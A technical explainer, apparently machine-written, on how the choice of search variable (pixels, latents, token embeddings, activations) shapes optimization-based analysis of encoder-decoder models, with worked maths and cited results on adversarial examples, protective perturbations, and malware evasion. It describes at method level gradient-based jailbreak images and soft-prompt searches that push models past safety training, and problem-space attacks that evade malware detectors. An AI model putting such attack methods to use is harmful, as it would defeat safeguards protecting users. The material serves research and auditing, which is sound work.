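# Choosing the input space for optimization-based analysis of models with encoders and decoders

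## Where an optimizer can search in a model with an encoder and a decoder

In optimization-based analysis, researchers study a trained model by searching for inputs or internal states that maximize a chosen objective. The objective may be the size of a classifier's error, the response of one artificial neuron, or the probability that a chatbot does something its developer trained it not to do. The search usually uses the same kind of gradient calculation that trained the model. Most large models first convert raw pixels or letters into a more compact or more convenient form, and the search can run over the raw input or any later form. This choice affects which failures researchers find and how serious those failures look.

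An image editor built on latent diffusion might receive a 512 × 512 photograph of a street and the instruction "make it snow". The photograph has three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers in total. An encoder, a network trained beforehand to compress pictures, turns these into a smaller array called a latent. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed this design because earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels and used much of their computation on detail that no viewer would notice. In Stable Diffusion, a well-known model of this type, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and the latent has four channels (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). The latent for this photograph therefore has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth of the original count.

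A tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, and a table supplies one vector for each token, its embedding. A text encoder turns these embeddings into vectors that reflect the sentence as a whole. The core model, which is the main network between encoder and decoder, combines the text with the photograph. In this case it is a denoiser. The editor adds random noise to the photograph's latent, the denoiser removes noise step by step, guided by the text vectors, and a decoder expands the final latent into a picture of a snowy street.

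An optimizer can search at almost any stage of the model. It can adjust the pixels, or skip the encoder and adjust the latent directly. On the text side, it can swap one token for another, or move the embeddings to values that match no token, which gives a soft prompt. It can also change activations, the vectors that the core model computes between its input and output. Another option is to adjust a latent, decode it, and give the resulting picture to another model under study. The quantity the optimizer changes is the search variable, and the set of values it may take is the search space. A person using the editor can supply only pixels and text. An optimized latent may fall outside the reachable set, which is the set of latents the encoder produces from permitted pictures.

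### What the search maximizes, and how

Adversarial examples are inputs that look ordinary to a person but that the model gets wrong. To find one, the optimizer searches for a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$ with correct label $y$ that maximizes the loss $L(x+\delta, y)$, which measures the model's error. Feature visualization shows what a part of a network responds to by maximizing that part's activation, $a(x)$, over all inputs $x$. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for harmful behaviour before someone else finds it. The optimizer maximizes $p(b \mid x)$, the probability of an unwanted behaviour $b$, such as complying with a request that safety training taught the model to refuse.

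Gradient ascent serves all three. For every number in the search variable, the gradient gives the rate at which the objective rises as that number rises. The optimizer nudges each number in the rising direction, computes the gradient again, and repeats. Left alone, this could turn the street into coloured static, so a search for adversarial examples has a perturbation budget, a limit on how far it may move from its starting point. Projected gradient descent is the standard way to respect one. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the rule, here with the current picture written out in the gradient:

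$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\alpha$ is the step size. The function sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the permitted changes, and the projection $\Pi$ replaces the result with the nearest permitted picture. Under the common $\ell_\infty$ budget, no pixel value may differ from its original by more than $\varepsilon$, so the projection clips each value to that range. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, a value that started at 0.50 and moves to 0.54 is clipped to 0.53.

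The starting point of such a search may have little effect on the loss it reaches. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Where that holds, a difference in loss between two search spaces is unlikely to come from the choice of starting point. But they searched only over pixels, in networks that classified handwritten digits and very small photographs, so the result may not hold for latents or embeddings.

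### Four architectures

In latent diffusion the encoder and decoder usually form a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together to compress and rebuild pictures, with a mild penalty that keeps the latents near a standard normal distribution. Some autoencoders compress much more than others. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent text-to-image model whose autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, as Stable Diffusion's does, but keeps 32 channels. It reduces a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels to 524,288 numbers, which is compression by a factor of 6, compared with 48 for Stable Diffusion. Searching the latent space is therefore much less constrained in this model than in Stable Diffusion. The core model takes the latent as 4,096 vectors of 128 numbers each. Vision researchers often call such vectors tokens, although they are continuous and are not drawn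 from a vocabulary.

A pure text-to-image model does not use its image encoder after training. Generation starts from random noise in the latent space and ends at the decoder, so there are no input pixels to search over. When a model edits an existing photograph, the encoder processes that photograph, so an optimizer can search over its pixels for an adversarial version.

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. Many join a vision encoder to an existing language model through an adapter, a small network that maps the encoder's output into the language model's embedding space. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the combined input as a single sequence in which the image vectors $\mathbf{p}$, produced by the adapter, come before the text vectors $\mathbf{e}$, which are rows of the embedding table. In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, an image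 of 896 × 896 pixels yields 4,096 patch vectors, average pooling reduces them to 256, and a linear map brings these to the language model's width (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Each of the 256 is the average of sixteen patch vectors, so changes that cancel within a group of sixteen never reach the language model.

The picture vectors $\mathbf{p}$ need not resemble any word. Krojer and colleagues compared them with the nearest entries of the embedding table, layer by layer in 15 models, and an AI judge found that these entries sensibly described only 32 percent of the vectors. The share rose to 68 percent when they instead used vectors that the language model computes for words in context. A search over pixels can therefore give the core model vectors that no typed sentence would produce.

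Some newer models drop the vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter model described in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) replaces a 550-million-parameter vision encoder with a single matrix multiplication on raw 48 × 48 pixel patches, plus position information and a normalization step. A search over pixels then differs little from a search over the vectors that enter the core model.

A third design turns pictures into discrete tokens. An encoder produces a grid of latents, a quantizer replaces each latent with the nearest entry in a finite codebook, and the core model receives only the entries' index numbers. In image generators such as those in *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026), the core model also generates such tokens one after another, and a decoder turns them back into a picture. Apertus 1.5, a family of open Swiss models, uses only the input half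 and outputs text. Its tokenizer maps every block of 16 × 16 pixels to one of 131,072 codes (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026), so a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. These tokens hold about 17,000 bits, compared with 6.3 million for the pixels, so a great many different pictures must share each token sequence.

Quantization leaves the optimizer without a usable gradient, because a slight change to a pixel either leaves the code as it was or flips it to another. Flips are not rare, though. Xu and colleagues found that a coarser number format in the encoder would change 7 percent of the codes, so some latents must be very close to a border between two codebook entries. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing gradient with an approximate one, called a surrogate gradient.

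Text-only language models are the simplest case. The tokenizer is the encoder, the core model works on embeddings, and a reverse lookup from tokens to characters is the decoder. (The term "decoder-only" describes a type of core model, not this decoder.) Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, which allows roughly 10<sup>108</sup> different sequences of 20 tokens, the length of a short image caption. No search can try them all, and because tokens are discrete, an optimizer can't move between them in small steps. Embeddings vary continuously, so an optimizer can follow a gradient through them, but it may end at embeddings that no text produces.

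### Variable, budget and objective

The phrase "an attack in latent space" can mean several things, because every search involves three separate choices: which variable the optimizer changes, in which space the budget applies, and at which point in the model the researcher reads off the objective. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* keeps them apart unusually well. In that 2023 paper the optimizer changes the pixels of a photograph, under a budget on pixels, to maximize

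$$\left\lVert f^{m}(x,p) - f^{m}(x^{\mathrm{adv}},p)\right\rVert_2$$

where $x$ is the original photograph, $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$ the altered one, $p$ the text prompt and $f^m$ the output of a module $m$ inside the editor. If $m$ is the encoder, the search changes pixels, within a pixel budget, to move a latent. The experiment covers eight modules, from the encoder through several kinds of layer in the denoiser to the decoder. The search space stays the same throughout, so any difference among the eight is a fact about where to read the objective.

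Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) varied the other two choices in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*. They aimed to alter an artist's pictures imperceptibly so that diffusion models fail to imitate them. One search changed pixels under a pixel budget, and another changed the latent directly under a budget on the latent. Both used the denoiser's error as the objective.

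| Search | Variable | Budget | Objective read at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | pixels | pixels | classifier's loss |
| *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* | pixels | pixels | one chosen module |
| Xue and colleagues, through the encoder | pixels | pixels | denoiser's error |
| Xue and colleagues, past the encoder | latent | latent | denoiser's error |
| Rando and colleagues | pixels | none | language model's output |

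The last row has no budget because the researchers wanted to know whether any picture, however odd it looked, could overcome safety training.

Budgets in different spaces are hard to compare. In the pixel searches that Xue and colleagues examined, the latent moved up to about ten times as far as the pixels, after normalization, so a tight limit on pixel changes still allowed large latent changes. The budget also doesn't have to be in the same space as the variable. A researcher could change a latent and limit how far the decoded picture strays from the original. Optimizing latents instead of pixels also changes the path that gradient ascent takes, even when the objective is the same. A report that a model is "robust in latent space" therefore means little unless it specifies the variable being optimized, the space in which the budget is measured, and the objective.

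### Who can search where

A user with black-box access to a hosted model can send pixels or text and see the output, but cannot get gradients or submit a latent or an embedding. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes two ways such a user can still search: estimating gradients from many queries, which is slow, or running the search on a different model whose weights are available and then trying the result on the hosted one. Both methods produce a raw input, so this user cannot yet trigger a failure that appears only under a soft prompt.

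Anyone who has the weights can search in any of the model's spaces and feed a made-up latent or embedding directly into the core model. The owner cannot undo a release of the weights. OpenAI notes in the model card for its open-weight *gpt-oss* models that it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access after release.

The developer has the weights too, along with earlier checkpoints, the training data and the training configuration. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts these three as part of white-box access, and gives the model's owner as the typical case. By repeating a search on earlier checkpoints, the developer can see at what stage of training a weakness appeared.

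Outside evaluators get whatever access the developer grants, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described in January 2026 as often only black-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a grey-box level between black-box and white-box access. Grey-box evaluators can observe input embeddings and some activations, while white-box evaluators also have full access to gradients and can change internal states. The boundary is a little blurred, since the paper also says that grey-box access permits some searches over internal states. An evaluator who can observe an embedding but not set it has no new search variable for optimization.

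Access can also differ between the parts of a system. MOSS-Image uses a ready-made autoencoder and text encoder from other published models, and Apertus does the same for its image tokenizer. If a hosted image editor uses a public encoder, an outsider who knows which one can download it, compute exact gradients through it, and search for pixels that change the latent, without having the core model's weights.

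## How changing the search variable changes what is found

A search over latents and a search over pixels can use the same model and the same objective and still return different inputs. Write $u$ for the search variable and $g$ for the parameterization, the function that turns $u$ into the model's input $x$. The optimizer then solves

$$\max_{u}\; J(g(u))$$

where $J$ is the objective. In a search over pixels, $g$ leaves $u$ unchanged. In a search over latents that ends in a picture, $g$ is the decoder. It need not be a neural network. *MRD* (2025), which probes how well vision models understand three-dimensional scenes, uses a physically based renderer, graphics software that computes a picture from a description of a scene and lets gradients flow back to that description.

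The optimizer can find only inputs that $g$ can output. With a renderer, every input it finds is a picture of some scene, which makes it easy to interpret. But if a vision model fails only on pictures that no scene could produce, this search will not find those failures.

Among the inputs that $g$ does output, some are easier to reach than others. Let $G$ be the Jacobian of $g$, the matrix whose entries $\partial x_i/\partial u_j$ give the rate at which each input value changes with each number in $u$. By the chain rule,

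$$\nabla_u J = G^{\top}\,\nabla_x J$$

so the gradient in $u$ is the gradient in $x$ multiplied by the transposed Jacobian. A step of gradient ascent changes $u$ by $\Delta u = \alpha\, G^{\top}\nabla_x J$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. For small steps, the input then moves by

$$\Delta x \approx G\,\Delta u = \alpha\, G G^{\top}\,\nabla_x J$$

If $g$ stretches one direction by a factor $\sigma$ (a singular value of its Jacobian $G$), the input moves $\sigma^2$ times as far along that direction as it would in a search over $x$ with the same step size. The factor is squared because the Jacobian enters twice, once in the gradient and once in the resulting change to the input.

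The parameterization also distorts perturbation budgets. If the optimizer can move $u$ anywhere within a ball of radius $r$, the input can move anywhere within an ellipsoid with half-axes $r\sigma_1, r\sigma_2$ and so on, one for each stretching factor. A decoder is nonlinear, so $G$ varies from point to point and the ellipsoid is accurate only near the starting point.

### A decoder with two latents and three pixels

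Take a decoder that maps the latent $(z_1, z_2)$ to the pixels $(3z_1,\ 0.3z_2,\ 0)$, where each number is a change from the starting picture. Let the pixel gradient be $(1,1,1)$, so that raising any pixel helps the objective equally. Then

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.3\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\0.3\end{pmatrix},\qquad G\begin{pmatrix}3\\0.3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}9\\0.09\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

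A search over pixels would raise all three pixels at the same rate. The search over latents never changes the third pixel, and it raises the first 100 times as fast as the second, although the decoder stretches the first only ten times as much. Projected gradient descent with sign steps reduces this bias. Both components of the latent gradient are positive, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ rise by the same amount and the pixels move along $(3, 0.3, 0)$, which still leaves the third pixel unchanged.

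A direction in which the search moves slowly can be almost as hard to notice as one in which it cannot move at all. Suppose the objective peaks where every pixel equals 1, with $J = -\tfrac12\lVert x-(1,1,1)\rVert^2$. At the start its gradient is $(1,1,1)$, as before. Gradient ascent over pixels with step size 1 reaches the peak in one step. Over latents, any step size above 2/9 makes the first pixel overshoot by more each time. A step size of 1/9 brings the first pixel to 1 immediately, but the second pixel then closes only 1 percent of its remaining distance per step. After 100 steps it is still 37 percent short. A researcher who stopped there could easily conclude that the second pixel hardly matters.

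A budget on the size of the change in $z$ may put changes in the slow direction out of reach. The unit ball in $z$ becomes an ellipse in pixel space with half-axes 3 and 0.3. A change of 0.5 in the second pixel fits within a unit ball in pixel space but lies outside the ellipse, because it needs $z_2 = 1.67$. A change of 2 in the first pixel lies inside the ellipse but outside the pixel ball.

The search over latents therefore favours failures that the first pixel can trigger alone. It misses every failure that depends on the third pixel and, under this budget, any that needs a sizeable change in the second. It may also look stronger than it is. If the gradient is $(1,1,1)$ everywhere, the best gain is $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ within the unit pixel ball and $\sqrt{9.09} \approx 3.01$ within the unit latent ball. But the latent solution moves the pixels by 2.99, so its gain per unit of pixel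 distance is only 1.01.

### What experiments show

Changing the search variable can help as well as hinder. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, an article on making pictures by optimization, describes preconditioning, in which the optimizer multiplies the gradient by a matrix to make a problem easier. This is equivalent to optimizing a different parameterization of the same input. The article also notes that an objective usually has many local optima, and that the parameterization affects which one the search reaches. Researchers who visualize features use both effects when they optimize Fourier coefficients or a generator's code instead of pixels.

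Changing the search variable can greatly change the path an optimizer takes, even when it hardly changes which inputs are reachable. In research on adversarial examples, for instance, pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Instead of clipping them, Carlini and Wagner's attack optimizes an unrestricted number $w$ for each pixel and sets $x = \tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)$, which can produce every value strictly between 0 and 1. A small gradient step on $w$ moves $x$ in proportion to the pixel gradient times the square of $dx/dw = 2x(1-x)$. This derivative is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 for a nearly black one at 0.01, so the mid-grey pixel moves about 640 times as fast for the same pixel gradient.

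In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) recombined the components of several known attacks into 576 attacks, ran them on seven datasets, and tested statistically when each component helped. This change of variables did worse in each of 86 significant comparisons that involved it. The slow movement near black and white is a plausible cause, at least for handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly close to one extreme or the other. However, the tests compare only performance, so they don't isolate a cause.

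The distortion of budgets also appears in real networks. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared a search over pixels with one over the internal features of an image network. Their feature search changed the mean and spread of each feature channel, and a trained decoder turned the result into a picture. They tested both searches on a small-photograph classifier that had been trained on adversarial examples from pixel searches, a method called adversarial training. Accuracy fell from 78 percent to 41 percent under the pixel search and to 7 percent under the feature search. The feature search moved the pictures 2.7 times as far as the pixel search did in pixel distance, but the two were within 4 percent of each other in feature distance.

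On larger photographs the order even reversed. When the searches aimed for a chosen wrong label, the feature search moved pictures farther than the pixel search in pixel space (69 units against 19) but less far in feature space (283 against 375). These feature distances are biased in favor of the feature search, because the researchers first rescaled each channel to remove its mean and spread. The feature search alters exactly those two statistics, so a perfectly decoded change would have counted as zero.

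Measuring the distortion for one encoder may not help much with another. Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differentiating image representations in terms of their local geometry* that two representations can have a similar overall structure but differ greatly in their sensitivity to small changes in a picture.

### From a representation back to a real object

So far $g$ has turned every search result into an input. A search that starts past the encoder returns a vector instead, and the researcher has to find an input that produces it. Computer security researchers know this problem well, because malware detectors usually work on a list of an app's features, and searching over such lists doesn't produce an app that can be installed on a phone.

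Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) state the problem generally in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space contains real objects, such as apps, and the feature space contains the vectors the classifier works on. A feature mapping $\varphi$ takes each object $o$ to its vector $x = \varphi(o)$. A search in feature space finds a change $\delta^*$ that causes a misclassification when added to $x$. The inverse feature-mapping problem is to find a real object whose vector is $x+\delta^*$ or close to it.

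Several objects may share one vector, but this is harmless because any of them will do. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *Inverting Neural Networks*. They invert a network layer by layer and add random vectors from each linear layer's null space, the directions that the layer maps to zero. These additions change the layer's input but not its output, so the method yields many images for one result. A vector that matches no object is a serious problem.

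When $\varphi$ is differentiable, as image encoders usually are, an optimizer can look for a matching input directly. For a target vector $h$ and a network $f$, *Readout Representation* (2025) writes the solutions as

$$\pi(h) = \arg\min_{x}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x), h)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared distance between the two vectors in its experiments on vision models. The optimizer always returns something. A large remaining distance is a warning that the target may be unreachable, or that the optimizer stopped too early.

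A trained inverse is faster but gives no such warning by itself. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) describes one design, which runs the encoder on many images, stores each image with its features, and trains a second network to produce the image from the features. All its training features therefore come from real images. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) cautions that an inverse trained on limited data may generalize poorly to sparsely covered regions of feature space. An optimized vector can easily fall in such a region, and the inverse will still output a picture. Encoding that picture shows whether it has the intended features.

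Software is harder, because its feature mapping is typically neither invertible nor differentiable. Suppose $\delta^*$ calls for one more function call in an app. The call needs valid parameters and imported code, and these add features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features and collect them in a vector $\eta$. If $T$ is the sequence of edits to the app, the result is

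$$\varphi(T(o)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

The attacker must be able to make the edits automatically. The edits must also preserve what the program does, leave it looking plausible to a person, and survive ordinary preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code. Meeting these constraints causes side effects that do not follow the gradient and so can help or hurt the attack.

The three-pixel example gives a simple case of $\eta$ if the three numbers are treated as a feature vector and only the decoder's outputs are real objects. Suppose a feature-space search returns $(1,1,1)$. The nearest real object is $(1,1,0)$, so $\eta = (0,0,-1)$. If the objective is the sum of the three numbers and the classifier errs only when that sum exceeds 2.5, the search result causes an error with a score of 3, but the real object scores only 2 and does not.

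Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that a real attack can exist only if some permitted change in feature space fools the classifier, and that this condition is sufficient if the attacker can realize every permitted feature change exactly ($\eta = 0$). An attacker who can set each pixel of an image independently can do this.

The necessary condition holds only if the permitted feature changes include every change that real edits can make, and a limit chosen for convenience may exclude some of them. One earlier attack on Android malware allowed at most 20 feature changes. Sec-SVM, a hardened malware classifier, takes more than 50 changes on average to evade, so it would look robust under that limit.

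In their main experiment, Pierazzi and colleagues tried to evade DREBIN, a standard linear classifier, and Sec-SVM, which builds on it. Both record which of thousands of features, such as permissions and web addresses, an app has. The dataset held about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. The researchers inserted pieces of benign apps into malicious ones so that the new code never ran. Beforehand, they had measured each piece's side effects by inserting it into a nearly empty app, and discarded pieces whose total effect made an app look more malicious. The search could therefore choose among real edits whose effects were roughly known.

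Every modified app that the editing software built without an error evaded detection, for both classifiers and for both a narrow and a confident margin. If build errors count as failures, the attack succeeded for 90 percent of the detected malware in the easiest setting and 73 percent in the hardest (Sec-SVM with a confident margin). The researchers blame software bugs for the errors, but errors were more common in the settings that demanded more changes, so some may reflect how hard the edits were. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to modify. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but real edits could supply them easily, so the feature count overstated the protection.

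An object may also be valid without serving its purpose. In an attack on a system that detects malicious network traffic, the edited packets must be valid and must still carry out the attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that existing work had not evaluated whether the packets still carry out the attack.

### Tokens and latents

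For a language model, the problem space is text, and the tokenizer and embedding table together form the feature mapping. At each position, the reachable set has one point per vocabulary entry, and the vectors of a soft prompt almost always lie between these points. Projection replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding. The difference between the two, $\eta$, can undo much of the gain from optimization.

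Machine code offers a close parallel. In *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023) studied three models that judge whether two pieces of machine code come from the same source code. They inserted instructions that never run and used gradients to make one function look like another. One model, SAFE, represents each instruction by an embedding, much as a language model represents a token, so they moved the embeddings freely and then rounded each to the nearest real instruction. The other two models, Gemini (unrelated to Google's) and GMN, count instructions of various types, so the search had to avoid negative counts.

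Across the three models, this gradient search succeeded on 22 to 56 percent of function pairs at the best setting for each model and dataset. When the researchers dropped the requirement that the result correspond to real code, success rose to between 86 and 99.8 percent. Most of the feature-space successes therefore failed when converted back to real code, at least with this rounding method.

For latents, the encoder is the feature mapping and the decoder is its approximate inverse. If $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder, the side effect of decoding an optimized latent $u$ is $E(D(u)) - u$. Xu, Tao and colleagues allow their search to make only changes that keep the average size of this side effect below a limit. Even without any search, encoding and decoding one of the small photographs moved its pixels 1.85 units, compared with 4.08 for the complete attack. This reconstruction alone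 lowered the classifier's accuracy only slightly, from 77.8 to 77.4 percent.

Whether the side effect matters depends on the model being studied. A separate classifier receives only the decoded picture $D(u)$, so any error it makes is real, even if $E(D(u))$ is far from $u$. An image editor's core model receives $E(D(u))$ instead of $u$ when a user uploads that picture, so a failure found at $u$ may disappear.

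### Failed searches and unreachable hits

When a search fails to find the kind of input it was looking for, the region it covered may contain none, or the optimizer may have missed one. Optimizers often miss such inputs. Sheatsley and colleagues found that only 34 percent of their attacks designed to change few pixels could bring a digit classifier's accuracy below 1 percent. On the same classifier, the best of these attacks did so by changing about a tenth of the pixels. Success on one model also does not guarantee a good search on another. In one comparison, the ten best attacks on an ordinary digit classifier had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one.

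Experiments by Capozzi and colleagues help separate the two explanations. Capozzi and colleagues also tried a gradient-free search that adds real instructions one at a time, so everything it finds is real code. The table shows the percentage of randomly chosen function pairs on which each method succeeded in its best setting.

| Model | Gradient search, then rounding | Search over real instructions |
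|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 31.6 | 27.5 |
| GMN | 38.3 | 59.7 |
| SAFE | 21.8 | 60.7 |

For SAFE, the gradient search missed an existing solution in real code for at least 39 percent of the pairs. Someone who had run only that search might have called SAFE the most robust of the three. Useless gradients probably didn't cause these misses, since the same search almost always succeeded without the real-code requirement. Where both methods failed, it is unknown whether a solution exists.

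A hit at an unreachable vector shows that the core model would misbehave if it received that vector. Some permitted input may have the same effect, and projection or inversion may find it or miss it. It is also possible that no input can cause the behaviour. The same doubt applies to optimized activations deeper in the core model, but not to a search over permitted raw inputs, where any hit is itself an input that causes the behaviour.

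To establish whether any input can trigger the behaviour, a researcher has to find one and run it through the whole model, or prove that none exists. Further optimization of a vector that the encoder cannot produce won't answer this question. An ordinary user can trigger the behaviour only if such an input exists, whereas anyone with the weights can insert the vector directly.

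## Searching over pixels through a continuous image encoder

Any failure that a search over permitted pixels finds in an image editor is real, but it is harder to tell which part of the editor caused it. Latent diffusion is the best-studied case, partly because artists and photographers can use such searches to protect their pictures from editing and imitation. Researchers call the nearly invisible change to the picture a protective perturbation, but it is technically an adversarial example, with the artist as the attacker.

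Many of the experiments use SDEdit, which edits a picture by adding noise and then removing it, as in the snowy-street example. The result stays close to the original if SDEdit adds little noise, but the denoiser has to generate most of the picture if it adds a lot.

### Two losses and the path back to the pixels

Let $E$ be the encoder and $\epsilon_\theta$ the denoiser, which receives a noisy latent and predicts the noise in it. The noisy latent is

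$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,E(x)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. One common objective is the denoiser's own training loss, which Xue and colleagues call the semantic loss:

$$L_S(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon\right\rVert_2^2$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over noise levels and noise samples. Maximizing $L_S$ means looking for pictures on which the denoiser predicts the noise badly. The other common objective, the textural loss, leaves the denoiser out:

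$$L_T(x)=-\left\lVert E(x)-E(y)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Maximizing the textural loss moves the latent of $x$ towards the latent of another image $y$. Among the published protection tools, AdvDM uses the semantic loss, PhotoGuard uses the textural loss (in the version that needs less compute), and Mist combines the two.

The optimizer needs the gradient with respect to the pixels. If $J_\theta$ is the Jacobian of the denoiser and $J_E$ that of the encoder, the chain rule gives

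$$\nabla_x L_S=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;J_E^{\top}J_\theta^{\top}\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon\right)\right],\qquad \nabla_x L_T=-2\,J_E^{\top}\left(E(x)-E(y)\right)$$

Read from right to left, the first formula propagates the denoiser's error back through the denoiser to the latent, then through the encoder to the pixels. The second starts at the latent. Both end by multiplying by $J_E^{\top}$, so even a search aimed at the denoiser favours pixel changes that strongly affect the encoder's output.

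Each latent number depends on many pixels, so an encoder can respond strongly to pixel changes too small to notice. Suppose one latent number were the sum of the 192 colour values in a block of 8 × 8 pixels. Random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ to these values would mostly cancel, typically moving the sum by $\sqrt{192}\,\varepsilon$, or about $14\varepsilon$. An optimizer that gives all the changes the same sign would move the sum by $192\varepsilon$.

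### How much of the damage comes from the encoder

Xue and colleagues argue that these attacks succeed mainly through the encoder and that the denoiser is robust. Part of their evidence is the measurement already mentioned, in which the latent moved up to about ten times as far as the pixels after normalization. They saw large latent changes with AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist. This is expected for PhotoGuard and Mist, whose losses reward moving the latent. The AdvDM result is more informative because its loss rewards only the denoiser's errors, yet the optimizer still moved the latent a long way.

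They also encoded perturbed pictures and decoded them without running the denoiser. The results had much the same flaws as the edited pictures, such as garish colours, blur or traces of the target picture $y$. This comparison, made by eye, suggests that the denoiser worked properly on a latent that was already corrupt.

If the denoiser had serious weaknesses, an optimizer should be able to exploit them by changing the latent directly. Xue and colleagues tried this with the semantic loss and a budget nearly ten times as large as in pixel space, and the predicted noise remained reasonable. They then tried budgets of 16, 32 and 256, compared with 16 in their pixel searches. Even at 256, the edited picture resembled the decoded version of the altered latent. A large change to the latent does change the output, because the altered latent decodes to a different picture, but the search could not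 make the denoiser add much further damage.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, got a similar result with DreamBooth, which teaches a model a particular person or object from a few pictures. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on optimized latents instead of encoded photographs. The latents decoded to pictures with odd changes of style, and the fine-tuned model produced very similar pictures.

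The choice of loss also matters. Xue and colleagues scored each edited picture by its similarity to the original, using features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A score of 1 means identical features. With mild editing, unprotected pictures scored 0.96, those protected by AdvDM 0.77, and those protected by PhotoGuard 0.65. PhotoGuard's loss therefore did more damage than AdvDM's, even though only AdvDM's targets the denoiser.

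More surprisingly, *minimizing* the semantic loss lowered the score to 0.74, slightly below the score from maximizing it. Minimization makes the denoiser's task easier, so the damage probably doesn't come from a weakness in predicting noise. Xue and colleagues suggest that minimizing the loss moves the image towards an average of the training data, which would explain the blurred edits they observed.

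Another variant dropped $J_\theta$ from the gradient, which halved memory and time while the protection stayed about as strong (0.78). The loss followed nearly the same curve with and without $J_\theta$, so the shortcut may be a good approximation of the full gradient. It still uses the denoiser's prediction error, so this result does not show that the denoiser is irrelevant.

An attack can succeed without using the denoiser at all. Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse*, used only the encoder, which holds 3.39 percent of the model's parameters. For each latent number $i$ the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. Their search changes the pixels to minimize

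$$\frac12\sum_i\left(\frac{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2}{v}-1+\ln\frac{v}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

which measures how far the encoder's output is from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$. As the means approach zero, the latent loses its information about the picture. The altered pictures disrupted editing in several latent diffusion models. Guo and colleagues point out that such models often have closely related encoders. The one in Stable Diffusion 2.0, for example, is a fine-tuned version of the one in 1.5. Their result shows that corrupting the latent is enough to ruin an edit, but it leaves open how the denoiser would fare against a search designed for it.

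### Diffusion models without an encoder

Pixel-space diffusion models are a natural comparison because their denoiser works directly on pixels. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) maximized the denoiser's training loss on three latent and three pixel-space models. For the pixel-space models, they replaced $z_t$ with a noisy picture $x_t$, which removes $J_E$ from the gradient. They then edited the original and perturbed pictures with SDEdit and measured the damage, mainly by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID).

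FID compares two sets of pictures, here the edited ones and a reference set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception v3 turns every picture into a feature vector. For each set, one computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these vectors, and then

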